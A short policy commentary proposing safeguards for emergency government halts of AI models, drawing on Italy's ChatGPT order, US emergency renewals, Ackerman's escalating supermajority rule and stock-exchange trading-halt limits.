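Wilkinson and colleagues want judicial limits and strict transparency for emergency powers over AI, but don't specify the details. Italy's rule on urgent orders is a workable model. It let the president of the data protection authority restrict ChatGPT at once, then gave the authority's board 30 days to confirm the decision. An expiry date does little if the official who gave the order can also renew it. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one declared over Iran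 in 1979 for more than four decades.

Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar, proposed a stronger version for terrorism in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature would then have to approve each two-month extension, by a simple majority at first and then by 60%, 70% and finally 80%. The same rules for AI would let a halt start quickly but make it harder to extend the longer it lasted. They could also let a minority of legislators block an extension and allow a dangerous model to resume, so a court or technical regulator might be better placed to judge extensions.

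Published reasons would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence about the jailbreak. Within a day, officials could publish the type of danger and the standard they applied. They could give the technical details only to the company and a reviewer.

Very short halts need fewer of these protections, because a mistaken halt does little harm. But a regulator could turn a one-day pause into a long ban by issuing the same order every morning. Stock exchanges prevent such repetition by allowing the 7% halt only once a day, so trading stops again only if the market falls much further. A law on AI could require new evidence for each new pause.
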